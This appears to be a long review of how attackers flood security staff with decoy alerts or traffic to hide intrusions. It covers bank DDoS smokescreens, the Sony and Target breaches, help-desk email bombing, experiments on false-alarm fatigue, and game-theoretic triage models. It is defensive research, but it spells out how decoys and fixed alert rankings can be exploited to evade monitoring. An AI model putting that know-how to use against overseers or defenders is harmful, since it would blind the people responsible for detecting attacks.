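Many DDoS attacks on banks in this period had nothing to do with theft. In 2016 the US Department of Justice announced charges against seven Iranians accused of flooding mainly US financial institutions between 2011 and 2013 on behalf of their government, according to a summary by Alston & Bird. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, recorded outages at banks in September 2012. Someone had claimed responsibility for them online and promised more attacks until a film was withdrawn. The outages came at almost the same time as the FBI's fraud alert, so a bank could easily have been robbed by one group and flooded by another in the same week.

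The evidence against coincidence is strongest for GameOver Zeus, because investigators could watch the attackers' equipment. Sandee and colleagues show a log, captured by the security company Dell SecureWorks, of ten commands sent to Dirtjumper between 6 and 13 November 2012. At least one was sent each day, and two were aimed at a login page. The researchers redacted the targets' addresses, so the log can't be matched with particular thefts, but they present it alongside the group's fraud cycle, in which flooding the bank was a regular step. It apparently didn't happen in every theft. Krebs on Security (2014) said DDoS attacks "frequently" accompanied the group's large thefts, while the FBI's 2012 alert, which covered more than one group, mentioned them in only "some of the incidents".

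That leaves no good estimate of how much money was stolen under cover of a flood. In a complaint quoted by Courthouse News, the US government put total losses from GameOver Zeus at over $100 million, including nearly $7 million from one regional bank in northern Florida. These figures cover thefts using stolen passwords, whether or not a DDoS attack accompanied them. The Department of Justice charged the alleged administrator, Evgeniy Bogachev, with conspiracy, computer hacking, fraud and money laundering, all of which a prosecutor could prove without showing why anyone flooded a bank.

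### Sony and Carphone Warehouse

The evidence is weaker for the two most famous breaches linked to a flood. In April 2011 intruders stole account details from Sony's PlayStation Network, a few weeks after the activist group Anonymous launched denial-of-service attacks on several Sony companies to protest a lawsuit. On 19 April Sony staff noticed that some machines were restarting when they shouldn't. The next day they found that data had left the network and shut the network down. On 1 May Sony discovered another theft, from its online games service. eWeek put the total for both thefts at about 101 million accounts.

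Kazuo Hirai, who ran Sony's games business, explained the delay in a letter to a committee of Congress, reproduced in GamesIndustry.biz's *Kaz Hirai's letter to Congress on the PSN breach*. He gave three possible reasons: the intruders were skilled, they used a flaw in the system's software, and the security teams were working hard to defend against denial-of-service attacks, "all perhaps by design". He conceded that Sony might never know whether the people behind those attacks were accomplices or had unwittingly provided cover for a thief.

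Hirai had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to a simple failure of security. HotHardware's *Sony Defends Actions In Letter To Congress, Blames Anonymous* argued that the intruders had probably come in by a route nobody was monitoring, in which case it didn't matter what the security team was busy with. Hirai's letter gives this some support. The games service was attacked at around the same time, and Sony's technical teams missed the theft there even after examining its network for an intruder, when they were no longer fighting a flood.

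The British phone retailer Carphone Warehouse announced in August 2015 that intruders had taken the details of up to 2.4 million customers. The Telegraph then reported that the hackers had used a DDoS attack as cover, in a story excerpted in *Carphone Warehouse hackers ‘used traffic bombardment smokescreen’* (Dissent, 2015). Infosecurity Magazine's *Carphone Warehouse Hackers May Have DDoS-ed Firm* traced the claim to one anonymous source.

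In *Did Carphone Warehouse hackers use a DDoS attack as camouflage?*, the security writer Cluley doubted that the source could know the hackers had done so. DDoS traffic comes from hijacked computers all over the world, so its addresses are unlikely to match the intruder's. He also suggested that the company might have mistaken the intrusion for a DDoS attack, since probing a server and copying millions of records from it can slow a website.

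The UK data protection regulator's later findings, summarised in RPC's *ICO fines Carphone Warehouse £400,000 following systemic data failures* (2018), suggest that the smokescreen was unnecessary. The intruder scanned the system with Nikto, a common vulnerability scanner, got in through a WordPress installation, and went unnoticed for about 15 days, which the regulator blamed on inadequate detection. The company had no firewall to monitor traffic to its web applications and no antivirus software on the servers, and some 30 to 40 staff knew the single password that controlled all of them. Hunton, another law firm, puts the final number of customers affected at more than 3.3 million and reports the regulator's finding that the attacker took control of the system quickly and easily.

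If there was a DDoS attack on Carphone Warehouse, it may have occupied the staff, but detectors had raised very few alerts for them to miss.

### Target, where nobody needed a flood

When the US retailer Target was breached in late 2013, its detector worked and was not flooded. Bloomberg Businessweek reported the following March that Target had recently installed malware detection software from FireEye. The software raised alerts on 30 November and 2 December, as intruders installed the programs that would carry stolen card numbers out of the network. Monitoring staff in Bangalore passed the alerts to Target's security operations centre in Minneapolis, where nobody stopped the intrusion. The alerts' generic label, "malware.binary", gave analysts little reason to choose them over others.

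Target removed the malware on 15 December, three days after the Department of Justice contacted the company. By then the thieves had about 40 million payment card numbers and personal details of up to 70 million people. Target acknowledged that its team had evaluated some of the intruders' activity and decided it didn't warrant immediate follow-up. The company also pointed to the vast number of technical events it logged every week.

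Ordinary working conditions caused the same failure that a flooder tries to cause. Security teams miss real alerts even when there is no flood, so the fact that Sony's staff or a bank's staff missed something during a DDoS attack doesn't show that they would have caught it otherwise.

### Email bombing

Criminals also use email bombing to flood one person's inbox with thousands of messages, often by signing the address up for newsletters. In the older version, the attacker has already got into the victim's bank or shopping account, and the sign-up confirmations bury the real alert, which is a receipt or a notice of a changed password or new payee. Many of the messages are hard for spam filters to catch because they come from legitimate companies. Email bombing is more like Stick than the bank thefts are, because the attacker produces the messages automatically and each one resembles something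 the recipient might need to read.

A newer version of the attack uses the flood as a pretext for a phone call rather than to hide anything. In May 2024 Microsoft described a criminal group it calls Storm-1811, which flooded employees' inboxes and then telephoned them, posing as their company's IT help desk and offering to fix the problem. Employees who accepted opened Quick Assist, a remote-support program included with Windows, and gave the caller control of their computers. Some of these intrusions ended with the attackers installing Black Basta, ransomware that locks an organisation's files and demands payment to unlock them.

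Sophos, a British security company, reported in January 2025 that other groups were using the same trick, with the fake help desk calling over Microsoft Teams. One employee had received more than 3,000 messages in 45 minutes. Later that year Sophos described an intrusion that began with only 24 messages in three minutes, followed by a call that appeared to come from the phone number of the victim's IT department. The intruders then copied hundreds of gigabytes of data.

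The flood in these cases is almost certainly deliberate, because the caller brings it up and offers to stop it. It wears down the employee's patience and caution, and 24 messages seem to be enough to do that. The phone call is the real warning sign, but the flood has just given the employee a good reason to welcome it.

### Whether a flood gives the attacker away

A common objection is that flooding is self-defeating because it alerts defenders to the attack. Snort's FAQ makes this argument about alert floods, and a bank whose website collapses certainly knows that someone is attacking it.

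In the bank thefts, the warning provided by a DDoS attack tended to come late. When Ascent's bank lost its website, the first transfers had already gone. Staff might still have recalled those transfers and blocked the ones on 26 December, but only if the people handling wire transfers knew about the attack and understood that it might be hiding a theft. In many organisations the team that restores a website has little to do with the team that approves payments. The FBI's alert advised banks to watch for spikes in web traffic and to notify the people responsible for wire transfers as soon as they suspected a DDoS attack, so that they would examine requests more closely. It also recommended having a second employee approve larger transfers and confirming transfers through a separate channel.

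This could work even though most floods are not cover for anything. Suppose a bank suffers 20 DDoS attacks a year, each lasting four hours, and one of them hides a theft. If the bank treats every flood as a theft alert, 5% of those alerts are correct, which is low but better than many intrusion detectors achieve. The bank would have to run extra checks on large transfers for 80 hours a year, and they might prevent a theft of several hundred thousand dollars. These numbers are invented, and the real share of floods that hide a theft is unknown. But the checks cost so little compared with a theft that they would be worthwhile even if the share were a good deal lower.

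An attacker can respond by flooding on days when there is no theft. If the Dirtjumper commands of November 2012 all went to one bank, its staff would have had to keep up the extra checks for eight days, and customers waiting for urgent payments would have started to complain. An attacker can also make the flood smaller. In Tom's Guide's *DDoS Attacks Pulling Attention Away from Bank Cyberheists*, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, described thieves who launched "low-power" DDoS attacks that were not meant to knock a bank's website offline for hours or days, and then took over the system that manages its wire transfers. Such an attack occupies the technical staff without alarming everybody else.

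A flood is also less suspicious when its target already has an explanation for it. Anonymous had made its grievance against Sony public, so Sony's staff knew why they were under attack and had no particular reason to look for a thief as well. The same was presumably true of banks during the Iranian and film-related attacks. A thief could strike during somebody else's flood without paying for one or revealing anything by starting it.

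The objection fails most clearly against the fake help desk, where the attacker wants the victim to notice the flood, worry about it and look for help. The usual defence is to hang up and call the help desk on a number the employee already has. Krebs similarly advised bank customers who find their bank's website down to call the number printed on their card and ask about recent transfers. But that call is hard to complete when a DDoS attack has sent thousands of other customers to the telephone. The FBI's version doesn't have this problem, because the warning only has to travel between two desks inside the bank.

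## Experiments on how false alarms change people's judgement

Experimenters can test whether false alerts impair judgement by giving two groups the same task, varying the share of alerts that are false, and comparing the results. The thefts and breaches can't show this, because nobody knows what the same staff would have done with fewer false alerts. Experimenters mainly look for the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond to real alerts less often or more slowly because many earlier ones were false. Axelsson expected this effect among security analysts too, but only on evidence from other kinds of work.

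### An experiment with two shares of false alerts

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) tested how false alarms affect people's judgement of security alerts. In autumn 2019 they recruited 52 people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mostly students from two computing courses, and later excluded one who failed an attention check. Each participant played a junior analyst who had to escalate each alert to a senior colleague or dismiss it.

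Every alert reported "impossible travel", meaning that one user had logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time separating the logins. It listed the number of successful and failed logins from each city, the type of internet provider, and the likelihood that the user was using a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a computer appear to be in another country. Roden and Layman (2020) modelled the alerts in *Cry Wolf* on real ones from the university's own systems. In one true alert, someone logged in from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart, through ordinary telecom providers and with no sign of a VPN. In one false alert, the cities were Miami and London, but the Miami login came from a traveller's phone that was still connecting through its home network. A written guide gave typical travel times and explained innocent causes like this one.

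After five practice alerts, each participant judged 50 more with no time limit. One group had 25 real alerts and 25 false ones, and the other had 7 real and 43 false (86%). The researchers didn't tell participants what share of alerts would be false or whether their answers were right.

| Result | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| Median detection rate | 83% | 86% |
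| Mean detection rate | 78% | 69% |
| Median precision of escalated alerts | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Mean share of all answers that were correct | 75% | 76% |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in detection was not. The paper's abstract describes precision as "47% lower", but the drop is 47 percentage points, or 59% in relative terms. The 40% increase in time given in the abstract is a relative change.

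### Why precision fell

Almost all of the fall in precision comes from the mix of alerts. The share of correct answers is a weighted average of two things, the detection rate and the share of false alerts that people rightly dismissed. The averages in the table therefore imply that participants escalated about 28% of the false alerts in the 50% group and 23% in the 86% group. If people in the 50% group had received the other list and behaved exactly as before, the result would have been:

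precision = (7 × 0.78) ÷ (7 × 0.78 + 43 × 0.28) ≈ 31%

On their own list, the same behaviour gives a precision of about 74%, so precision would fall by 43 points even if nobody's judgement changed. Layman and Roden suggest that people who see more real alerts learn to recognise false ones better, but very little of the fall remains for this to explain.

People in the 86% group escalated about two false alerts for every real one, while those in the 50% group escalated one false alert for every three real ones. A senior analyst reviewing the escalations would notice the extra work, even though the juniors in both groups judged alerts about equally well.

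The time result has a different problem. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, the master's thesis that first reported the experiment, Roden (2019) admits to a mistake in handing out the access codes. All 20 students in an information security class ended up in the 50% group, although the later paper describes the assignment as random. Most of the volunteers from outside the two classes went into the 86% group, and they took an average of 23.6 minutes, compared with 16.7 for all participants.

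There were about eleven of these volunteers. If they had all been in the 86% group, the other students in that group would have averaged about 16 minutes, compared with 14 in the other group, a gap of two minutes instead of five. False alerts probably do slow people down, since Layman and Roden cite earlier experiments in which unreliable alarms had the same effect, but the 40% figure may be much too high.

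Participants in the 86% group didn't feel more burdened. On a standard workload questionnaire, the two groups rated the mental demand almost identically, and the 86% group reported slightly less frustration, though the difference wasn't significant. This is weak evidence about alert fatigue in a real job, because a quarter of an hour is too short for people to get very tired of false alerts.

### Whether people missed more real alerts

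The experiment is too small to show a serious loss of detection or to rule one out, so the detection result is not evidence against the cry-wolf effect. The mean detection rate was nine points lower in the 86% group, although the median was slightly higher. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in means, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 3. Each person had only seven real alerts, so a single miss changes their detection rate by 14 points.

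The result also depends on which alerts count as real. In the thesis, Roden rescored the same participants' answers as if the second group had seen only two real alerts, one of them intentionally obvious, so that 96% of its alerts were false. With this scoring, the second group detected 98% of real alerts, compared with 84% for the first group. Roden concluded that a high share of false alerts may improve detection because analysts learn what normal activity looks like and notice anything out of place.

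In the published paper, the two real alerts had become seven. The types of alert that Roden and Layman describe add up to 25 real and 48 false, but the totals they state are 30 and 43, so they had apparently reclassified five alerts from false to real. The two sets of averages together imply that participants in the second group had escalated those five a little more than half the time. If the people who wrote the alerts changed their minds about some of them, it is hard to say that the students judged those alerts wrongly.

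### When real targets are very rare

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) did find a loss of detection. In a simulated clerical job, 30 people each handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, depending on the group. According to Roden, participants first practised on 20 emails, half of them attacks, and had to identify at least 80% of the attacks to continue. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. People at the 1% rate were also the slowest to respond.

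Layman and Roden suggest that detection may suffer only when nearly all the items people review are harmless, as they were in the 1% group. That is plausible, but each person in that group saw only about three attacks, so this estimate is imprecise too. The participants were also screening ordinary email, not messages that a detector had already flagged as suspicious. The experiment therefore shows the effect of attacks being rare, which is not quite the same as the effect of losing trust in a detector that keeps raising false alerts.

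There is much more evidence from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag scan or a tumour in an X-ray. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the proportion of targets people missed. Trained radiologists and security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare.

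Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1–30% of trials had a target with one in which 40–60% did. They used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell targets from harmless items from their willingness to report a target:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

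H is the detection rate, F is the share of harmless items that the person reports as targets, and z converts each proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher sensitivity, d′, means the person is better at telling targets from harmless items. A higher criterion, c, means the person wants more evidence before reporting a target, so c works like the threshold of an automated detector.

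When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one. Their criterion became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but the direction is very consistent. People could still tell targets from harmless items about as well as before, with no reliable change in sensitivity.

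Some of this reluctance is reasonable. To make the fewest errors, a person should report a target only if the evidence favours it by more than (1 − p) ÷ p to 1, where p is the share of items that are real. That ratio is 1 when half are real, about 6 when 86% of alerts are false, and 99 when 99% are false. But this rule applies only if a miss and a false report are equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the required ratio when 99% of alerts are false falls back to 1. A security analyst who still followed the simple rule would then miss attacks that were worth checking.

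### Why feedback matters

Caruso and colleagues found a considerably larger shift in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people presumably learn to expect nothing next time. In the studies they review, a simulated driving task produced the effect only with feedback. In a task of spotting cancerous blood cells, feedback made both novices and experts stricter, while rarity without feedback had no significant effect on either.

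Without feedback, people can shift the other way. In some sorting tasks, when one category became rare, people began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. Similarly, one participant in the 86% group of the security experiment reported seeing only a few alerts that clearly needed escalating but escalating many more to be safe.

This may help explain why Layman and Roden, who gave no feedback during the main task, found no clear loss of detection. Applying the formulas to their group averages gives a sensitivity of about 1.4 in the 50% group and 1.2 in the 86% group, and a criterion of −0.1 and 0.1. The criterion moved only slightly in the expected direction, and the difference could easily be chance. Their result is compatible with research on visual search, and mainly suggests that the effect is weak when people never learn whether they were right.

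Layman and Roden argue that the lack of feedback reflects real security work. This is true of many alerts that an analyst dismisses, but not of those that a few minutes' checking shows to be innocent. An analyst who confirms dozens of these false alarms in a shift gets something close to trial-by-trial feedback, so the laboratory result may understate the problem.

The same research offers a possible remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including making them work in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback, though this also increased false alarms. Layman and Roden cite a related experiment by Dutt and colleagues with simulated security alerts.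 In a test where 32% of alerts were real, people who had trained with 52% real alerts detected more real ones and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones than people who had trained with 12%.

A security operations centre could do something similar by planting test alerts and telling analysts afterwards how they did, but the benefit isn't guaranteed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over screening each scan twice. Test alerts also use up follow-up capacity, which a centre lacks during a flood.

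### When people can't check the alarm

Bliss and others have instead studied alarms whose reliability people know in advance. According to Layman and Roden's summary, operators who are told that an alarm system is right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time respond to roughly that share of its alarms. Bliss and colleagues called this "probability matching" in 1995.

Probability matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes real alarms from false ones. When 25% of alarms are real and an operator responds to a random 25% of them, the operator catches only a quarter of the real events and still wastes three responses out of four. Responding to every alarm would catch them all, and if that takes more effort than it is worth, ignoring every alarm would be better than matching. People often do respond to all alarms or none when the alarms come with too little information to verify them.

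The students had plenty of information, and they behaved differently. In the group where 86% of alerts were false, they escalated about 15 of the 50 alerts and found nearly five of the seven real ones. If they had strictly matched their escalation rate to the share of real alerts, they would have escalated seven, and choosing those at random would have found one real alert on average. This suggests that the cry-wolf effect is a greater danger where staff have no quick way to check an alert, and that the quality of the information attached to alerts is therefore important.

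Roden also cites an experiment by Bliss and Dunn, published in 2000, in which people responded less often, less accurately and more slowly when the number of alarms and the share of false ones both rose. This is closer to flooding than the student experiment, in which both groups had 50 alerts to judge.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

Analysts mean different things when they call an alert false. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people working in security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres in Britain, Bulgaria and India. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. But six agreed that current intrusion detection systems were inadequate, and seven disagreed.

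The interviews helped to explain this. The 99% in the title comes from a lead analyst who said that nearly all the alerts were false but that the team still had to look at them. Other interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, from what one called "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matches activity that has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may report an outdated version of Java at a company that knowingly keeps old versions running. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed 99% were benign triggers, but they based this on the impressions of experienced analysts, not on a count of alerts.

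Harmless activity can look suspicious. One customer sold furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting a table, so every sale triggered an alert for a database attack. The analyst considered the rule poor but said they couldn't turn it off because it was also meant to detect real attacks. Another team spent time investigating a sudden surge of network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. The networking staff, who sat beside them, hadn't known about the tool either.

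Many of the false alerts that the students saw were benign triggers. The user really had logged in from two distant places, and a VPN or a phone explained why. Someone who keeps finding such explanations has less reason to distrust the detector than someone whose detector reports events that never happened. The students' results may therefore not apply to a detector that is wrong most of the time.

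Analysts also have reasons to escalate that the students didn't. Some of the centres monitor other companies' networks for a fee, and one engineer said that most analysts there were afraid not to report an alert to the customer. Reporting these alerts protects against misses but passes false alerts on to the customer.

### How working analysts investigate

Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, observed five junior analysts at a commercial centre as they thought aloud through 400 investigations, with each of 200 alerts given to two analysts. Real attacks were too rare to study, so the researchers replayed ten attacks into the centre's sensors, which produced 22 of the alerts. The other 89% were false alerts, a share close to the higher one in the student experiment. Because this share was the same for every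 analyst, the study can't show how false alerts affected their judgement.

The analysts' checks could fail because they often relied on assumptions about an alert without considering all the relevant evidence, and because they switched back and forth between parts of the software in no clear order. The researchers then built a tool to help analysts investigate alerts and tried it with four other analysts. On alerts from real attacks, this group gathered all the relevant information in significantly fewer steps.

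Kersten and colleagues had earlier tested the structured procedure behind the tool and found that it raised the odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%. With that increase, an analyst who is right 75% of the time would be right about 89% of the time. If the improvement holds up, it is larger than any difference in accuracy that the student experiment found between its two groups, and the centre could achieve it without removing any false alerts.

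### What changes when the false alerts are deliberate

None of these experiments had an adversary who added false alerts to hide a real attack. Sawyer and Hancock come closest. They varied how rare attacks were, and they discuss making attacks artificially rare to exploit the person instead of the software. But everyone in their experiment handled the same number of emails, at their own pace. A flooder makes attacks rarer by adding false alerts, which leaves the analyst with less time for each alert and less reason to expect a real one.

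In the student experiment, people in the 86% group spent an average of 21 seconds on each alert and escalated 23% of the false ones. At those rates, a junior analyst would need about six hours to sort through 1,000 equally convincing induced alerts and would pass 230 on to senior colleagues. If each of those took ten minutes, the senior colleagues would need another 38 hours. This is probably a low estimate, because real investigations usually take longer than 21 seconds.

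A flooder could also choose between two kinds of decoy. Convincing ones take longer to check and generate more escalations, so they mainly use up analysts' time. Decoys that an analyst can dismiss at a glance take less time, but each one confirms again that there was nothing to find, and the research on feedback suggests that this makes people reluctant to report a real target. That research studied visual search, so applying it to analysts is an inference. An experiment could test it fairly easily by giving analysts the same few real attacks and a fixed amount of time, while varying the number and kind of decoys.

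## A mathematical model of flooding an alert desk

None of those experiments included a flooder, but a mathematical model can include one. In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) model flooding as an "informational denial-of-service" attack, in which decoys called feints hide the real attacks. Their setting is the control room of an industrial plant. In one example, an attacker keeps entering wrong passwords for a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins cause so many alerts that the operator doesn't respond to the temperature alert in time.

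### An operator who keeps getting interrupted

In the simplest version of the model, alerts arrive randomly at an average rate of β per second, and the operator needs d seconds to inspect each one. The operator tries to look at everything, so they switch to each new alert as soon as it appears and queue the unfinished one for later. A fast attack may succeed before the operator returns to its alert.

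The operator finishes an inspection only if no alert arrives for d seconds, and the probability of that is e^(−βd). Software can help by muting the next m alerts, for instance by showing them in a pale colour without a sound. The operator then finishes as long as no more than m alerts arrive during the inspection:

chance of finishing = p × [sum from n = 0 to m of e^(−βd) × (βd)^n ÷ n!]

Each term in the sum is the probability that exactly n alerts arrive in d seconds. The factor p is the chance that the operator, given enough time, can tell whether the attack is real.

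Suppose that p is 1 and d is 20 seconds, the average Huang and Zhu assume for a real attack that the system has labelled highly critical. With one alert a minute, βd is 1/3 and the operator finishes 72% of inspections. With one every ten seconds, βd is 2 and the operator finishes 14%. Muting the next three alerts raises this to 86%, but the operator doesn't see those three.

| Time between alerts | Inspections finished, no muting | Inspections finished, next three muted | Share of all alerts finished, next three muted |
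|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 72% | over 99% | 25% |
| 10 seconds | 14% | 86% | 21% |
| 5 seconds | 2% | 43% | 11% |
| 1 second | almost none | almost none | almost none |

Muting helps much less when measured by the share of all alerts finished, shown in the last column. An operator who opens only one alert in four and finishes 86% of those finishes 21% of all alerts. If a real alert is equally likely to fall anywhere in the stream, muting three alerts for each one opened raises its chance of a full inspection from 14% to 21%. Muting two raises it slightly more, to 23%. At one alert a minute, muting does harm, because the operator could have finished most of the alerts that the software hid.

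Much of the damage comes from operators switching to a new alert before they finish the current one. When six alerts arrive each minute, an operator who always finishes the current alert completes three of them, while one who keeps switching completes fewer than one. At one alert a second, the first operator still completes 5% of the alerts and the second almost none. Requiring operators to finish what they have started would therefore be a simple defence, although in a power plant the new alert may well be more urgent than the old one.

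The alert rate and the inspection time matter only through their product, a result Huang and Zhu call the Product Principle of Attention. Halving the inspection time therefore helps as much as halving the alert rate. With one alert every ten seconds and no muting, cutting the inspection from 20 seconds to 10 raises the chance of finishing it from 14% to 37%. Tools that gather the relevant information for an analyst could shorten inspections.

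Interruptions also affect inspections of real attacks more than inspections of feints. Huang and Zhu assume that an operator needs only 8 seconds on average to recognize a feint with the same high-criticality label. At one alert every ten seconds, the operator would finish 45% of those inspections, about three times the share for real attacks. During the flood, the operator would therefore mostly learn that alerts were false. In visual search, this kind of feedback makes people reluctant to report a real target.

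### What muting achieved in simulations

In the full model, attacks target either the plant's controllers or its data centre, and the system labels each alert as low or high in criticality, with some mistakes. Operators may stay with an alert instead of always switching. They also slow down if too many new alerts arrive during an inspection. Huang and Zhu take this idea from the Yerkes–Dodson law, a psychological finding that people perform best under moderate stress.

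A reinforcement learning program decided how many alerts to mute, from zero to three, by trying out actions and learning which ones led to lower costs. It learned a separate rule for each of the four combinations of target and criticality. The simulated plant gained $500 when the operator identified a real attack on the controllers and $100 for one on the data centre. Every alert that the operator didn't open or didn't finish cost $300. Huang and Zhu define the risk as the expected total of these costs over time, with later ones counting for less.

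Without muting, the risk was between $1,377 and $1,620, depending on the kind of alert. With the best muting rule it was between $1,153 and $1,358, a reduction of 16% to 20%. The best rule in this test was to mute three alerts every time, which was the most the program was allowed to mute, so a higher limit might have worked better still. Muting helped most when the operator was easily distracted. It cut the risk by around $200 if a single interruption reduced the operator's efficiency, but by only about $50 if the operator could take two without slowing down.

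An unfinished feint costs the same $300 as an unfinished real attack, so a 20% lower risk doesn't mean 20% fewer missed attacks. Huang and Zhu chose the arrival rates, inspection times and costs themselves, partly from earlier literature, and did no tests with people. The formula clearly shows how interruptions can defeat an operator, but the percentages depend on those assumptions.

### How the price of a feint changes the attack

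Huang and Zhu also asked how an attacker should divide a fixed budget between feints and real attacks. They gave the attacker $270 for a 24-hour shift and set the price of a real attack at four cents.

When a feint cost a tenth as much as a real attack, the risk rose steadily with the share of feints. Once feints made up more than 80% of the total, muting gave no benefit, likely because the money buys too many alerts for muting to offset. At 80% feints, $270 pays for about 24,000 alerts a day, or one every 3.6 seconds, so five or six would arrive during a 20-second inspection and muting would remove only three of them.

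When a feint cost half as much as a real attack, an even mix of the two created the most risk. The same budget then bought 9,000 alerts, one every 9.6 seconds. Spending it all on feints would have produced only 13,500 alerts and no real attacks. At that price, more feints would not have added enough alerts to make up for the real attacks they replaced.

So the defender benefits from making feints harder to produce, as checks for a completed connection or a vulnerable target already do. In this model, such measures can matter more than muting, which stops working when feints are easy enough to produce.

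The even mix probably doesn't apply to most thefts, however. In the simulation it means 4,500 real attacks a day, each of which adds to the damage. A thief who needs only one wire transfer to go through would use the rest of the budget on decoys, even if each decoy took half as much effort as a real attack. In practice, a decoy may also take far less than a tenth of the effort, since breaking into a bank takes weeks of preparation while a tool such as Stick can send hundreds of decoys a second.

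### Why attackers can exploit a fixed ranking

An attacker might also exploit the muting itself. If the software always mutes the three alerts after the one an operator opens, an attacker could send a conspicuous feint and follow it immediately with the real attack. The program that chooses the muting rule keeps learning and might eventually respond, but Huang and Zhu tested it against attack patterns they had set in advance, not against an attacker who was studying the rule.

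A fixed ranking of alerts has the same weakness. Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, in *Don’t Bury your Head in Warnings*, give the example of an organisation that inspects only the alerts from its most valuable systems. An attacker who learns this can attack the less valuable ones indefinitely without anyone investigating. The attacker doesn't need to flood the desk, because ordinary false alerts already use up the analysts' time.

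An invented example shows how choosing at random which type of alert to examine can help. Suppose a team receives 99 false alerts of type A and 99 of type B each day and can examine 100 alerts. An attacker makes one attack, which raises one alert. The team loses 3 units if it misses an attack of type A and 1 unit if it misses one of type B. The attacker knows the team's policy but not which type it will examine on a given day.

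| Policy | Chance of missing A | Chance of missing B | Attacker's best choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always examine A | 0% | 100% | B | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin each day | 50% | 50% | A | 1.5 |
| Examine A with a probability of 75% | 25% | 75% | Either | 0.75 |

Always examining type A, the more dangerous type, guarantees that an attack of type B succeeds. Choosing between them with a fair coin is even worse, because type A alerts then go unexamined half the time. The best policy is also random, but it favours type A while examining type B often enough that the attacker gains nothing by switching to it.

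Schlenker and colleagues found the same order in larger simulations. They designed their model with experts from the US Air Force, whose networks generate millions of alerts a day, thousands of which remain after automatic screening. Analysts in the model differ in how fast they work and which attacks they are good at recognising. The researchers generated 30 random games with 20 systems, five attack methods and ten analysts. A missed attack meant a loss of between 1 and 10 units, and the attacker always chose the best reply to the defender's policy. With four types of alert, the average loss was 7.52 units under the optimised random policy, 9.09 when analysts investigated the highest-priority alerts from the most critical systems first, and 9.65 when analysts were allocated purely at random.

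### Finding the right odds

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017) presented what they believed was the first study of alert triage against an attacker who adapts. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before choosing. The defender commits to a probability for each ordering of the alert types, then draws one ordering each day and works through it until the budget runs out. The attacker knows these probabilities and picks the attack with the highest expected gain. This assumption is reasonable because an attacker can often get the same software and work out what it would do.

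Analysts examine alerts of the same type in random order. Otherwise an attacker could time an attack so that its alert came at the end of the queue.

The best probabilities are hard to calculate with more than a few types of alert. Seven types can be put in 5,040 orders. Laszka and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. They therefore start with a few orderings, find the best probabilities for those, and keep adding orderings that would improve the result. They build each new ordering one type at a time, always adding the type that helps most. With seven types, this took less than 17 seconds on average instead of more than nine minutes, and the defender's loss was close to the minimum.

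They also applied the method to the electronic medical records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where the concern is that staff look up patients without a good reason. Over five weekdays in 2016, 14,531 users opened records about 8.5 million times and triggered 863,989 alerts. One type of alert flagged users who had the same surname as the patient, and another flagged users who lived within a quarter of a mile of the patient. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers used only three departments and 12 patients. Their quick method again came very close to the exact solution. They didn't compare either one with a fixed ranking, so the experiment doesn't measure how much randomising helped.

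*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) adds a limit on how much of the budget each type of alert can use. The limits leave analysts time for other types during a flood of one type, which could otherwise take up the whole day whenever that type came first in the ordering. Suppose a team gets 100 alerts of each type and examines at most 50 of each, so a real alert has a 50% chance of being examined. If a flooder adds 900 alerts of type B, the chance falls to 5% for type B but stays at 50% for type A.

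The attacker can still hide a real attack among false alerts of the same type. Yan and colleagues set this possibility aside. Their method relies on an estimate of how many false alerts to expect, and they put the chance that an adversary successfully manipulates this number at "almost zero", because doing so would take far more effort than a few undetected attacks are worth. That is reasonable for a nurse who would have to open hundreds of other records to disguise reading a neighbour's medical file, but much less so on a computer network, where free tools generate false alerts automatically.

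### Training triage against an attacker who learns

These early games covered a single period, such as one day. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) extends the game over many periods, with both sides reacting to what has happened so far. The attacker can see how many alerts of each type are waiting and which ones the defender has examined before, while the defender sees only the waiting alerts.

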